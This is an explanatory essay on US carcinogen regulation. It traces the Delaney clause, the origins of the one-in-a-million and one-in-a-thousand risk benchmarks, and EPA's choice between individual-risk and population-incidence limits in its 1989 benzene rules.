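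The judges' main reason was the wording of the law on colours. For other hazards, it required FDA to weigh several factors, including how much of a dye people would be exposed to. For carcinogens, it barred FDA from listing any dye found to induce cancer. Courts normally presume that an agency may ignore trivial matters unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", and the judges found that here it had been. The House committee had also rejected a proposal much like FDA's. The judges reasoned that if Congress would not let the agency permit a dose below a supposed threshold, it could hardly have meant to permit a dose with a small but real risk.

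FDA also suggested that "induce cancer" was a legal term, and that a substance could cause tumours in laboratory animals without inducing cancer as the clause meant it. The judges rejected this argument too. Animal tests already used high doses in 1960, and Congress had known that the clause would depend on them.

The judges thought Congress might have had understandable reasons for such a strict rule. Cancer greatly alarmed the public, and several members of Congress regarded colours as almost worthless. Delaney said that they had no value "except so-called eye appeal". Banning a few dyes would therefore have seemed a precaution that sacrificed little, and Congress could change the law later if it proved to be a mistake.

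However, the rule could make cosmetics more dangerous. A manufacturer forced to give up a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million could replace it with a dye that posed some other risk of one in 10 million. The judges gave this example and noted that nobody seemed to have pointed out the problem to Congress. The industry warned that the same reading would threaten ordinary foods, since researchers had linked even some vitamins and proteins to cancer in animals. The judges replied that food law has a separate exemption for substances generally recognised as safe, and that Congress would surely act if the exemption proved inadequate.

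The cosmetics industry asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. FDA had lost the case, but the Department of Justice's brief *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* opposed the request on the government's behalf, and the Court declined to hear it.

In 1992 another appeals court applied the same strict reading to pesticides in processed food. Congress then removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause through the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which allows them if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's combined exposure. The clause still applies to other food additives and to colours. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food and oral medicines because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said it does so through a mechanism that does not occur in people.

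### Which premise gave way

The argument for a limit of zero has three premises: the law requires a safe limit, "safe" means free of risk, and every dose of a carcinogen carries some risk. Courts, Congress and EPA avoided the conclusion in different ways, or accepted it:

| Law | Premise given up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 112 (vinyl chloride) | "Safe" means free of risk | EPA must decide what risk is acceptable |
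| Workplace safety law (benzene) | "Safe" means free of risk | OSHA must show a significant risk before it regulates |
| Drinking water law | The binding limit must be safe | A safe goal, and a binding limit as close to it as feasible |
| Clean Air Act, section 109 (ozone and soot) | None openly | Limits above zero |
| Delaney clause (dyes) | None | A ban |

The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 separates health goals from enforceable limits. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1987), EPA sets a nonbinding goal at a level where no harmful effects are known or expected, with an adequate margin of safety. The binding limit must be as close to that goal as is feasible. EPA can therefore set the goal for a carcinogen at zero without forcing every waterworks to close. This is more candid than calling the feasible limit safe, but feasibility alone does not guarantee that the remaining risk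 is small.

Section 109 has no such division, and the courts do not let EPA consider the cost of meeting its standards. In 1997 EPA tightened its limits for ozone and fine particles. Its scientific advisers had found no apparent threshold for either. They had warned that EPA could no longer set a limit by finding the lowest level with an observable effect and subtracting a margin, and that choosing a particular ozone limit was a policy judgement. EPA's analysis also predicted early deaths from particles at concentrations the new rules allowed. Yet EPA's head, Carol Browner, told reporters that "it is not a question of judgment" but of science.

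Coglianese and Marchant argue that this hid a policy choice from the public. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling defends EPA. She points out that failing to find a threshold is different from proving harm at every dose, and that EPA may consider some effects too slight to count as adverse. Both points are correct, but neither supports Browner's statement. Deciding which effects are slight is itself a judgement, and early deaths are not a slight effect. In practice EPA had accepted some risk under section 109, as it must under section 112, but it had not said how much or why.

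None of the three court decisions rested on a finding that carcinogens have thresholds. Bork came closest to questioning the science. He wrote that a straight line drawn down from high doses gives even the smallest dose a risk above zero because of "the rules of arithmetic", not because of evidence. This fairly describes extrapolation for many chemicals, but it leaves out the biological arguments for a straight line. Bork used the point only to show that EPA needed discretion, and his reading of "safe" would be the same even if every dose of vinyl chloride were proven harmful.

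The Delaney clause does not depend on the third premise either, although Congress passed it because of that premise. Once FDA finds that a dye induces cancer in animals, the clause bans the dye even if it has a threshold. Better evidence about low doses therefore cannot exempt a dye from the ban, although it can change a limit under the Clean Air Act.

### Did the courts rewrite the laws?

Section 112 did not contain the words "acceptable risk", and critics can fairly ask where the court found them. Judge Skelly Wright had raised a related objection when the panel first ruled for EPA in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*. Dissenting in part, he argued that the text made the decision depend only on health and never mentioned feasibility. There was also evidence that Congress had been prepared to accept serious economic harm. According to a summary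 Muskie presented in 1970, a plant might have to close if it had no way to control its emissions, and some standards might allow no measurable emissions.

Bork argued in his opinion that Congress had considered a ban and dropped it. The Senate's 1970 bill would have prohibited emissions of a hazardous pollutant unless evidence showed they were harmless, but the final law left the limit to the EPA Administrator's judgement. In his summary, Muskie said only that plants might have to close in some cases. Bork also thought it impossible that Congress had meant to shut down whole industries without any member mentioning it. This last argument is less convincing, because members may not have realised how many pollutants lacked a known threshold.

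A footnote in the opinion gives a better reply. Apart from mercury, every pollutant that EPA had listed under section 112, or planned to list, was a carcinogen without a known threshold. If each required a limit of zero, the instruction to provide an "ample margin of safety" would have had almost no use. EPA's reading was no closer to the text, since it replaced a judgement about health with one about technology. The court also accepted much of Wright's point by excluding cost from the decision about what is safe. When Congress rewrote section 112 in 1990, it kept the phrase "ample margin of safety" and allowed EPA to keep using the two-stage approach.

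The objection has more force against the Benzene plurality. The workplace law already required OSHA to protect workers as far as was feasible, so OSHA could apply it without a test of significant risk. The plurality's reading sensibly prevents OSHA from imposing large costs to remove tiny risks, but Marshall had good grounds for saying that Congress had not asked for that limit.

Even a sound reading of section 112 leaves officials to choose how many cancers are acceptable. Rehnquist thought Congress should make that choice, and Thompson wanted Congress to take more control of the balance between risks and benefits. When judges leave the choice to Congress, as they did in the dye ruling, elected representatives keep the decision but may take years to make it or never make it. Congress changed the rule for pesticides nine years after that ruling and still has not changed the rule for dyes.

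## Where did one in a million and the other risk limits come from?

The one-in-a-million limit grew out of an example in a statistics paper, and the one-in-a-thousand benchmark for workplaces came from an illustration in a court opinion. Agencies later found better reasons for some of their numbers. But none of those reasons came from toxicology, which can estimate the risk from a dose but can't determine how much risk people should have to accept.

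### From one in 100 million to one in a million

Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, the cabinet secretary responsible for FDA advised Americans not to buy cranberries, because some contained traces of a weedkiller that caused cancer. His department then asked the National Cancer Institute for help deciding which levels of such substances were safe. Mantel and Bryan wrote their 1961 paper in response. Their figure of 1 in 100 million for "virtual safety" was only an example, and Mantel later said of it, "We just pulled it out of a hat", according to Kelly's *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991).

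FDA needed a numerical risk limit because of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that farmers gave cattle to make them grow faster. Around 1970, researchers linked DES to vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The Delaney clause bars carcinogenic additives, but in the 1960s Congress had made an exception for animal drugs that left "no residue" in food. Chemists can never show that a residue is zero, only that it is too small for their test to detect, so the detection limit had become the safety standard.

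Rodricks (2019), in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, recalls objecting as a young FDA scientist to basing legal limits on what instruments could detect. A potent carcinogen could be legal at a higher level than a weak one because it was harder to detect. The standard also tightened whenever instruments improved. For aflatoxin, a mould poison found in peanuts, the detection limit had fallen fifteenfold by 1972, and enforcing the new limit would have meant destroying much of the crop.

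In 1973 FDA proposed to start from a tolerable risk instead, calculate the dose that carried this risk, and require a test sensitive enough to detect that dose. FDA took both the method and the figure of 1 in 100 million from Mantel and Bryan, and called the resulting level "arbitrary but conservative", as Rosenthal and colleagues note. FDA changed the figure to one in a million in its final rule of 1977.

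Accounts differ on why FDA changed the number. Rosenthal and colleagues say that FDA raised it when it replaced Mantel and Bryan's curve with a more cautious straight line. Rodricks similarly recalls that Peter Barton Hutt, FDA's chief lawyer, proposed the new number together with the straight line. The National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* attributes the new number to public comment. Kelly found that FDA received only two comments on the proposed rules, although it had specifically asked for views on the number.

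It makes sense to change the number and the method together, since a target risk means little without the calculation behind it. Take Mantel and Bryan's example of 100 mice that develop no tumours:

| Method | Target risk | Permitted share of the tested dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel and Bryan's curve | 1 in 100 million | 1/8,300 |
| Mantel and Bryan's curve | 1 in a million | 1/1,100 |
| Straight line | 1 in a million | 1/45,000 |

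Combined with a straight-line dose-response model, the new target gives a limit about five times stricter than the old one, even though the target itself looks a hundred times more lenient.

FDA wanted a very small risk because almost everyone in the country ate meat. Rosenthal and colleagues calculate that if 200 million people each carry a lifetime risk of one in a million, the expected result is 200 cancers, or fewer than three a year.

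In a later version of the rule, FDA conceded that it could not rule out traces of a drug in food, so it defined "no residue" as a concentration with an insignificant cancer risk, on the order of one in a million. Kelly reports that FDA had called this risk "essentially zero" and had warned against treating it as the definition of an acceptable residue. Other agencies nevertheless adopted it as a target for water, waste and pesticides. In 1991 she surveyed officials who used the number, and none knew where it came from, though one guessed that it was the chance of being struck by lightning.

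Kelly, a toxicology consultant, says that cleaning up every waste site until the risk is one in a million is like limiting motorway traffic to one mile an hour. She is right that FDA chose the number for a different purpose, but its casual origin does not make it wrong. Whether it is too strict depends on how much it costs to meet and how many people benefit.

### One in a thousand at work

In the Benzene case, the Supreme Court plurality used two examples to illustrate what it meant by a significant risk. It said that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene might well be. It left OSHA to draw the line between the two.

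These two risks are closer than they look, because the first is the risk from a single drink. Someone who has eight drinks a day for 70 years has about 200,000 drinks, which would bring the lifetime risk to about 1 in 5,000. The plurality gave no reason for choosing one in a thousand, but OSHA adopted it as a benchmark.

Accident statistics are a better argument for a limit of one in a thousand. According to the National Academies, data from 1984 implied that a worker in a private company with 11 or more employees had a 2.9 in 1,000 chance of dying from work over a 45-year career. The chance was between 0.9 and 1.8 in 1,000 in services, and between 7.6 and 18.6 in 1,000 in dangerous occupations such as mining. A cancer risk of one in a thousand is therefore about the same as the risk of dying from work in one of the safer kinds of job.

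The benchmark determines when OSHA may regulate, but it does not cap the risk that remains afterwards. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1987 appendix, OSHA first determines that a hazard poses a significant risk and that a rule would reduce it. It then sets the lowest feasible limit, and finally looks for the cheapest way to achieve it. Feasible limits can leave large risks. For the limits OSHA set, the National Academies list estimated risks of 5 to 16 in 1,000 for benzene and 39 in 1,000 for acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics. OSHA called such risks acceptable but did not claim that they were insignificant.

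The usual reason for allowing workers a risk of one in a thousand, rather than one in a million, is that they are paid. Some studies have found that riskier jobs pay more. But workers can demand extra pay only for risks they know about, so this argument is weaker for an invisible carcinogen than for the obvious dangers of mining. Workers with few other options may also have to take a job whatever its risks.

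### The range for contaminated sites

The risk range used for contaminated land comes from Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. In 1986 EPA's manual for the programme called for remedies that reduced the cancer risk to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. Kelly believes this was the first use of "acceptable risk" in any environmental guidance. In 1990 EPA wrote a narrower range into its rules, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million.

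Officials start from one in a million at each site but do not have to achieve it. They can accept a higher risk, up to 1 in 10,000, because of conditions at the site or the limits of a remedy, and in some circumstances they can exceed that. An EPA lawyer who helped draft the rules explained that a single strict number would have ruled out many remedies before officials could compare them. This is a good reason to have a range, but it doesn't explain its endpoints. The upper end matches, though, the presumptive limit that EPA had adopted for hazardous air pollutants in 1989.

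### What agencies did in practice

In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) looked for a pattern in 132 federal decisions about carcinogens. They searched regulatory notices and supporting documents for cases in which an agency had estimated the risk before deciding whether to act. For each case, they recorded any available estimates of the risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed and the number of expected cancers. They took these estimates at face value because they wanted to know how officials responded to them.

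Population size on its own did not predict whether an agency would act. But when Travis and colleagues plotted individual risk against expected cancers, they could draw two lines through the decisions:

| Lifetime risk to the most exposed person | Small population | Whole US population |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above | 4 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

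For example, EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from plants that made elemental phosphorus, although the most exposed people had an estimated risk of about 1 in 1,000. EPA said that this risk might well have justified regulation if it had been the only consideration, but that it expected the plants to cause very few cancers in total.

Between the two lines, agencies decided mainly on cost, regulating when saving a life cost less than $2 million and leaving the risk alone when it cost more. Above the upper line, they acted regardless of cost. The evidence on cost was limited to 23 chemicals.

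Travis and colleagues called the agencies surprisingly consistent and suggested adopting the two lines and the $2 million figure as explicit guidelines. However, they had drawn the lines after seeing the decisions, so the fit is not surprising. Predicting new decisions would have been a better test. They also had to use 19 workplace decisions to fill in the part of the plot where small populations face high risks.

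Before 1980, officials generally agreed that one in a million was the negligible level whatever the size of the population. The decisions to tolerate higher risks in small populations all came after 1983, under the Reagan administration. Kelly cites the review as evidence that federal agencies in effect accept a risk of about 1 in 10,000, but they do so only for small populations.

Other evidence makes the agencies look less consistent. Kelly notes that the target risks in EPA's rules for arsenic differed by a factor of a million. Sadowitz and Graham (1995) found that differences persisted between and within agencies. Some variation is expected if agencies consider population and cost, but those factors don't easily explain a millionfold difference for one substance.

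Regulation usually did not reduce the risk to one in a million. The National Academies cite a 1988 review in which 70% of regulated carcinogens still had an estimated risk above that level, and 30% had one above 1 in 10,000.

### Why toxicology cannot supply the number

Regulators can start from a threshold when they set a limit, but a straight line through zero has no point where the risk changes from unacceptable to acceptable. Better data can change the dose that corresponds to a risk of one in a million, but they cannot show that one in a million is the right risk to choose. Rodricks says FDA's choice was a matter of policy, not science.

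People who defend a particular number therefore most often compare it with everyday risks, such as workplace deaths. This helps people understand how large a risk is, but the accident figures are counts of actual deaths, whereas the cancer figures are usually upper bounds. People also tolerate some everyday risks because they benefit from them or cannot avoid them, so the fact that a risk is common does not justify imposing another of the same size.

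Travis and colleagues appealed to past practice. Following earlier decisions treats similar cases alike and spares agencies from arguing about the risk limit each time. But it also repeats any mistakes in those decisions, and it can be circular. A former FDA lawyer told Kelly that one in a million had been repeated so often that it came to look like firm policy.

Another approach is to ask the public. Shrader-Frechette (2024), in *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, discusses research that asked lay people when an involuntary lifetime risk of premature death becomes too small to think about. The typical answer was 1 in 770,000, close to one in a million. A risk became intolerable at about 1 in 570. Shrader-Frechette sees many strengths in this approach but questions how well the answers account for context and combined exposures, and how well respondents understood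 such small probabilities. Even so, surveys provide evidence about people's values, which regulators need when choosing a limit.

Economists generally prefer to compare the cost of reducing a risk with the number of cancers it would prevent. Under this approach, the acceptable risk depends on the cost of reducing it and the number of people exposed. Suppose that a clean-up reduces each person's risk from one in 10,000 to one in a million, and that society will pay $2 million to prevent a cancer. If 2,000 people live nearby, the clean-up prevents about 0.2 cancers and is worth up to about $400,000. If 200,000 people live there, it is worth up to about $40 million. The calculation depends on the accuracy of the risk estimates. The law can also rule it out, as it does when EPA decides what level of a hazardous air pollutant is safe.

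### Fixed numbers and their critics

Rosenthal and colleagues call a risk limit written into law a "bright line". Its main attraction is predictability, because a company knows what it has to achieve and people living near different factories are entitled to the same protection. It also makes officials more accountable. Anyone can compare an estimated risk with one in a million, but it is hard to prove that an agency has failed to provide an "ample margin of safety".

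Numerical risk limits may also speed up regulation. A 1984 New Jersey law required the state, as far as feasible, to limit each carcinogen in drinking water to a level that would cause cancer in no more than one in a million people who drank the water for life. Within three years, officials had recommended standards for 22 toxic compounds. Under the vaguer Clean Air Act, EPA had regulated only seven carcinogenic air pollutants by 1989. Drinking water and factory emissions raise different problems, so the numerical limit may not explain the whole difference.

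Critics answer that a sharp limit gives a false impression of precision. The calculations for benzene varied nearly 300-fold with the analyst's assumptions, so whether a factory met the limit could depend on who did the calculation. Wisconsin dealt with this by writing the method into its water rules, which set a limit of 1 in 100,000 and specify a straight-line model for an adult who weighs 70 kilograms, drinks two litres of water a day and eats 20 grams of locally caught fish. This prevents officials from choosing convenient assumptions but makes it harder to adopt better science later.

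A numerical risk limit can also hide value judgements. If a rule allows each of 250 waste sites to cause 0.8 cancers a year, every site may look acceptable, although together they cause 200. Someone has to decide whether to count the sites separately, and the limit doesn't show that decision. But vague wording hides even more, as it did in EPA's 1976 standard for vinyl chloride. With a number, the public can at least see how much risk the agency has accepted.

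A range of acceptable risks is a compromise that guarantees a minimum of protection while leaving officials room to consider cost and the number of people exposed. For new waste incinerators, New Jersey officials treated risks below one in a million as negligible and risks above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and judged those in between case by case. This gave them discretion over a hundredfold difference in risk, so a range works best if officials also have to explain each choice within it. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a single acceptable risk should apply everywhere.

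### Who should decide

The National Research Council's 1994 committee considered the closely related question of whether scientists should recommend the principles behind EPA's default assumptions. *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* reports that many members thought scientists should not, because weighing society's values is a job for people the public has chosen, directly or indirectly, to represent it. These members thought a recommendation from scientists would give the false impression that science could settle the matter.

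Other members replied that refusing to recommend anything was also a policy choice, and that experts should be heard because the principles also involved scientific questions. The public's representatives have an even stronger claim to choose the level of acceptable risk than to choose a default assumption, because the level of acceptable risk involves less science. Scientists can estimate how many people might fall ill and explain how uncertain that estimate is, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide how many cancers are acceptable.

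Congress nearly set a risk limit itself. In 1989, the main clean air bills in both houses would have used numerical risk levels to set emission standards for toxic pollutants from factories. The law Congress passed in 1990 used a number only to identify which sources needed further regulation, and did not say how much risk those sources could ultimately pose.

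## Should a limit protect the most exposed person or the whole population?

Regulators who set a risk limit such as one in a million must decide whom it protects, and their choice affects which polluters exceed it. A remote plant that would cause one cancer in a thousand years can fail a limit on the risk to its most exposed neighbour but pass a limit on the total number of cancers. Passing would leave its neighbours at high risk. EPA had to choose between these limits in 1988 and 1989, when it reconsidered its benzene rules after the vinyl chloride ruling.

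### Two measures of the same pollution

Maximum individual risk (MIR) is the estimated excess lifetime risk of a person who breathes the highest modelled concentration of a pollutant 24 hours a day for 70 years. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1988) explains that the agency looks for the highest concentration at places where the census shows people live. Multiplying that concentration by the unit risk gives the MIR.

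Population incidence is the estimated number of cancer cases a year among everyone exposed. Pollution thins out with distance, so EPA sorts people into groups with similar risks and adds the groups together:

cases a year = the sum over groups of (people × lifetime risk) ÷ 70

Dividing by 70 converts cases over a lifetime into cases a year. Here are two invented sources, each of which gives everyone around it the same risk:

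| | Remote plant | Urban source |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 100 | 20 million |
| Lifetime risk to each person | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in a million |
| Cases over 70 years | 0.05 | 100 |
| Cases a year | 0.0007 | 1.4 |
| Meets an MIR limit of 1 in 10,000? | No | Yes |
| Meets a limit of one case a year? | Yes | No |

The remote plant would cause about one cancer every 1,400 years, but each of its neighbours has 100 times the risk of a person in the city. The urban source would cause 2,000 times as many cancers, though no one's risk would be high by most regulators' standards.

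The maximum individual risk (MIR) is the risk to the most exposed person, but people often confuse it with an average risk. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) puts the average lifetime risk of dying in a motor accident at 5 in 1,000, which means about 150 deaths a year in a city of two million. A factory in the same city with an MIR of 5 in 1,000 might cause no more than one death in 20 years, because hardly anyone lives where the concentration of its emissions is highest.

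Estimates of incidence depend on the linear no-threshold model. If risk is proportional to dose, two people who each breathe one part per million of benzene add as much to the total as one person who breathes two. It also makes no difference to the total whether one person lives in a house for 70 years or ten people split those years. If there is a threshold, neither statement is true, and a large population with tiny doses may contribute no cases.

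### Four proposals for benzene

In 1984 EPA had withdrawn proposed benzene standards for three kinds of source because it thought the risks too small to regulate. It had considered cost and feasibility along with health, which the vinyl chloride ruling later forbade when deciding what is safe. EPA therefore asked the D.C. Circuit to let it reconsider, and in July 1988 it published four possible ways to decide what risk was acceptable:

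| Approach | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| A | Decided case by case from all the health evidence, preferably with an MIR of 1 in 10,000 or less |
| B | No more than one cancer case a year from each category of source |
| C | An MIR of no more than 1 in 10,000 |
| D | An MIR of no more than one in a million |

The four approaches differed only in how EPA would decide what was acceptable. All used the same second step, providing an ample margin of safety.

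EPA set out arguments for both measures. Supporters of an individual limit thought it unfair for the acceptability of a person's risk to depend on how many other people shared it. Supporters of incidence replied that the law protects "public health", which suggests counting the harm to everyone. Incidence is also less sensitive to modelling errors. A mistake about wind or terrain can badly distort the estimate for one house, but such mistakes tend to average out over a large population.

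EPA applied the approaches to other pollutants and showed what a single measure would miss. About 200 million people lived within 50 kilometres of the country's 50,000 coal-fired boilers, which release small amounts of radioactive material. Their individual risks were below one in a million, but together they amounted to more than one case a year. Approach B would have required action on the boilers, while neither limit on individual risk would have. But Approach B would have accepted four categories of source with an MIR between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, because so few people lived near them.

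As with waste sites, a limit on incidence depends on which sources officials count together. Splitting one category into two would double the number of cases allowed.

Approach D would have been extremely hard to meet. In EPA's preliminary estimates for 1,878 sources of 19 carcinogens, about 85% of the sources had an MIR above one in a million, and about 40% would have had to cut emissions by at least 99%. Uranium mills would have had to cover their waste heaps with soil to keep in radon, a radioactive gas. Even that would not have worked for the largest heaps, because ordinary soil contains radium, and the soil needed to cover them would itself have given off enough radon to break the limit.

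Some supporters of Approach D cited FDA's long use of a one-in-a-million risk level for residues in food as a precedent. But one commenter pointed out that FDA's estimates used average consumption and concentrations, not the worst case. The same risk level is much stricter when applied to someone who spends 70 years at the most polluted house.

### Risks that people already live with

The vinyl chloride ruling told EPA to decide which risks were acceptable "in the world in which we live". EPA took this literally and surveyed everyday risks. The examples in its 1988 proposal include:

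| Source of risk | Individual lifetime risk | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Radon in homes | Up to between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | 5,000 to 20,000 cancers |
| Driving | About 1 in 100 | About 50,000 deaths |
| Natural background radiation | About 3 in 1,000 | About 10,000 cancers |
| Tripping and falling | About 1 in 10,000 | About 470 deaths |
| Industrial chemicals called PCBs in fish, at FDA's limit | 7 in 100,000 | 34 cancers among heavy fish eaters |
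| Rabies | About 1 in 10 million | 1.5 deaths |

(The risk for driving is twice the figure EPA used a year later.)

EPA concluded that no single level of risk was acceptable in every case, partly because people care whether they chose a risk. It complained that the court had made it judge acceptability without weighing the benefits and other factors "that EPA (or anyone) would normally consider".

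EPA later defended its limit of 1 in 10,000 partly by saying that it fell within the range of the survey. This is a weak argument, because a range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million would include almost any limit. EPA also cited its own earlier decisions to control individual risks to about 1 in 10,000. Those decisions are better evidence of what regulators had accepted, but agencies had sometimes tolerated higher risks. According to the National Academies, risks tolerated in the 1980s included 3 in 1,000 from zinc-oxide plants and secondary lead smelters, and 8 in 10,000 from plants that made vinylidene chloride, a chemical used in plastics.

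### The rule EPA adopted

More than 275 comments arrived. Industry mostly favoured the case-by-case approach, while many private citizens, state agencies and public-interest groups wanted a limit of one in a million. Almost nobody supported the limit of one case a year, because industry thought it too strict and narrow and public-interest groups thought it too weak.

Some commenters argued that only a trivial risk could be acceptable, and cited the court decision that had banned two cosmetic dyes. EPA replied that the court in the vinyl chloride case had used driving, which is far from a trivial risk, as an example of an acceptable one. Other commenters wanted to allow risks as high as those from driving or natural background radiation. EPA rejected this too, saying that risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 were unacceptable for the benzene sources it was considering.

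The final policy, published in September 1989, combined parts of all four proposals:

1. **Decide what risk is acceptable.** EPA presumes that an MIR of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. It then weighs other evidence about health, including incidence, the number of people at each level of risk, diseases other than cancer and the uncertainty of the estimates. It may accept a higher MIR or reject a lower one, but it may not consider cost.
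2. **Provide an ample margin of safety.** EPA tries to bring as many people as possible down to a risk of about one in a million or less. At this step it considers cost and feasibility as well as health.

The presumption changed EPA's judgment of coke by-product plants. Under the case-by-case approach in 1988, EPA would have called their existing risk acceptable, even though it put the MIR at 6 in 1,000. In the final rule, it revised the estimate to 7 in 1,000 and called the risk unacceptable.

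### What the rule did about benzene

EPA applied the policy to four categories of source. A fifth category, plants that made maleic anhydride, had already switched from benzene to butane because butane was cheaper.

| Source of benzene | MIR before | MIR after | Cases a year before | Cases a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vents at ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000 | No change | 0.003 | No change |
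| Storage tanks | 4 in 100,000 to 4 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Coke by-product plants | 7 in 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Equipment leaks | 6 in 10,000 | No change | 0.2 | No change |

Ethylbenzene and styrene are ingredients of plastics. State rules had already cut emissions from their process vents by at least 98%, leaving a risk well below 1 in 10,000 and about one cancer every 300 years. Controlling the remaining vents would have cost about $200,000 a year and prevented one cancer every 500 years, or $100 million per cancer prevented. EPA thought this cost disproportionate and did not require the controls.

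Coke by-product plants recover chemicals from the gas that coal gives off when steelmakers bake it into coke. EPA required controls that would cut their benzene emissions by 97%. It estimated the remaining risks as follows:

| Lifetime risk | People | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.0002 |
| Between one in a million and 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 0.01 |
| Below one in a million | 70 million | 0.04 |

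About 80% of the remaining cancers would occur among people whose individual risk was already below EPA's target of one in a million. If the straight line is correct, a cancer in this group matters as much as any other. But the estimates for this group are the least reliable, because they depend on the line at the smallest doses and the pollution model at the greatest distances.

Stricter controls on these plants would have cost another $6 million a year, or about $300 million for each cancer prevented. EPA refused to set a fixed price for preventing a cancer, so this figure did not automatically determine its decision. Still, it was far above the $2 million per life saved beyond which, Travis and colleagues had found, agencies usually did not regulate.

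For three of the four categories, EPA accepted emissions whose estimated MIR exceeded 1 in 10,000, at least at the top of the range, arguing each time that the estimate was too high. For equipment leaks, for example, EPA's calculations assumed that about 3% to 5% of valves leaked, but recent reports from 25 plants showed an average of 0.27%. EPA thought it had overstated emissions by a factor of 5 to 20 or more, which would bring the MIR down to about 1 in 10,000 or less.

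That was a reasonable use of new evidence. But some commenters had warned that if officials could adjust for uncertainty when deciding what was acceptable, their decisions might look biased or arbitrary. They wanted EPA to apply the numerical limit first and consider doubts about the estimate later, when setting the margin of safety. EPA replied that ignoring the quality of an estimate would be unscientific. It was right about the science, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether officials adjusted for uncertainty because the evidence justified it or because it gave them the result they wanted.

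### Seventy years at the same address

Industry also objected to the assumption that someone breathes the highest concentration all day for 70 years. Few people live in one house all their lives, people spend some of their time away from home, and many factories close before 70 years have passed. Commenters suggested assuming exposures of 15 to 35 years and between 4 and 22 hours a day. In a linear model, shortening the exposure reduces the risk in proportion, so a maximum individual risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 47,000 for someone who leaves after 15 years.

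EPA acknowledged that the 70-year assumption was partly a policy judgement but defended it, noting that some plants outlive the average and others expand instead of closing. Using an average plant lifetime would imply that nobody could be exposed for longer. EPA also noted that counting only time outdoors at home would treat exposure everywhere else as zero.

This defence works if the aim is to protect a person who stays for life, but it does not make the MIR a good estimate of a typical neighbour's risk. The objection about people moving house matters much less for incidence, because another person usually moves in. If the plant closes, however, both the MIR and the incidence estimate are too high.

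The MIR is also not a true maximum. EPA's model usually assumed flat ground, so it could underestimate concentrations on nearby hills. Like EPA's other cancer estimates, its benzene estimate made no allowance for unusually susceptible people. The "most exposed person" is therefore someone with high exposure and ordinary sensitivity.

### Several plants in one place

Someone who lives near several factories breathes pollution from all of them. In its 1989 rule, EPA listed the effects of neighbouring plants and of other pollutants among the factors it would weigh. But it said it would not routinely evaluate exposure to several chemicals, because this would be difficult and perhaps impractical. It also considered other sources of benzene irrelevant, since each standard covered only the emissions in question.

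EPA argued that neighbouring plants rarely made much difference to the maximum individual risk. Concentrations fall quickly with distance, so two plants would have to be within about 200 to 300 metres of each other for their combined effect to matter. Proximity did not affect incidence, because under a linear dose-response model the cases from each plant add up.

This is fairly convincing for two isolated benzene plants, but less so for a large industrial complex. EPA assessed process vents, storage tanks and equipment leaks as separate categories, although a styrene plant could have all three. If five sources in different categories each give the same household a risk of 8 in 100,000, each source meets the 1 in 10,000 benchmark, but the household's total risk is 4 in 10,000. Even if EPA counts the cancers correctly, it will miss this higher risk unless it adds up the household's risks.

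The problem is greatest where industry is concentrated, as in the 85-mile stretch of the Mississippi between New Orleans and Baton Rouge that residents call Cancer Alley. *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* (Gardiner, 2026) describes residents' years of demands for tighter limits on petrochemical plants. A resident's total risk is a better guide to whether the place is safe than the risk from each category alone, but using it makes it harder to say which plant should reduce its emissions.

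### One in a million as a trigger

The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Acts to Sharply Cut Emissions of Benzene* reported in 1989 that EPA officials thought the court's process took too long. The Bush administration wanted industry to install the best available controls and EPA to examine the remaining risk afterwards.

Congress adopted this order in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. EPA first sets standards based on what the cleaner plants in an industry achieve, then reviews the remaining risk some years later. If a carcinogen still gives the "individual most exposed to emissions" a lifetime risk of one in a million or more, EPA must issue a further standard that provides an ample margin of safety.

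Environmental groups challenged EPA's reading of this wording after the agency reviewed its rule for organic chemical plants in 2006. EPA had estimated that the highest individual risk was about 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, and decided that the existing controls were enough. The Natural Resources Defense Council argued that EPA had to reduce any risk above one in a million to below that level. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit disagreed. It held that a risk above one in a million requires EPA to act but does not determine how much the agency must reduce it, and that Congress had let EPA keep its 1989 approach.

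The most exposed person therefore has a stronger right to a review than to any particular level of protection. A plant with an MIR of 50 in a million exceeds the trigger for review, but EPA can still decide that the existing standard provides an ample margin of safety.

### Ethylene oxide

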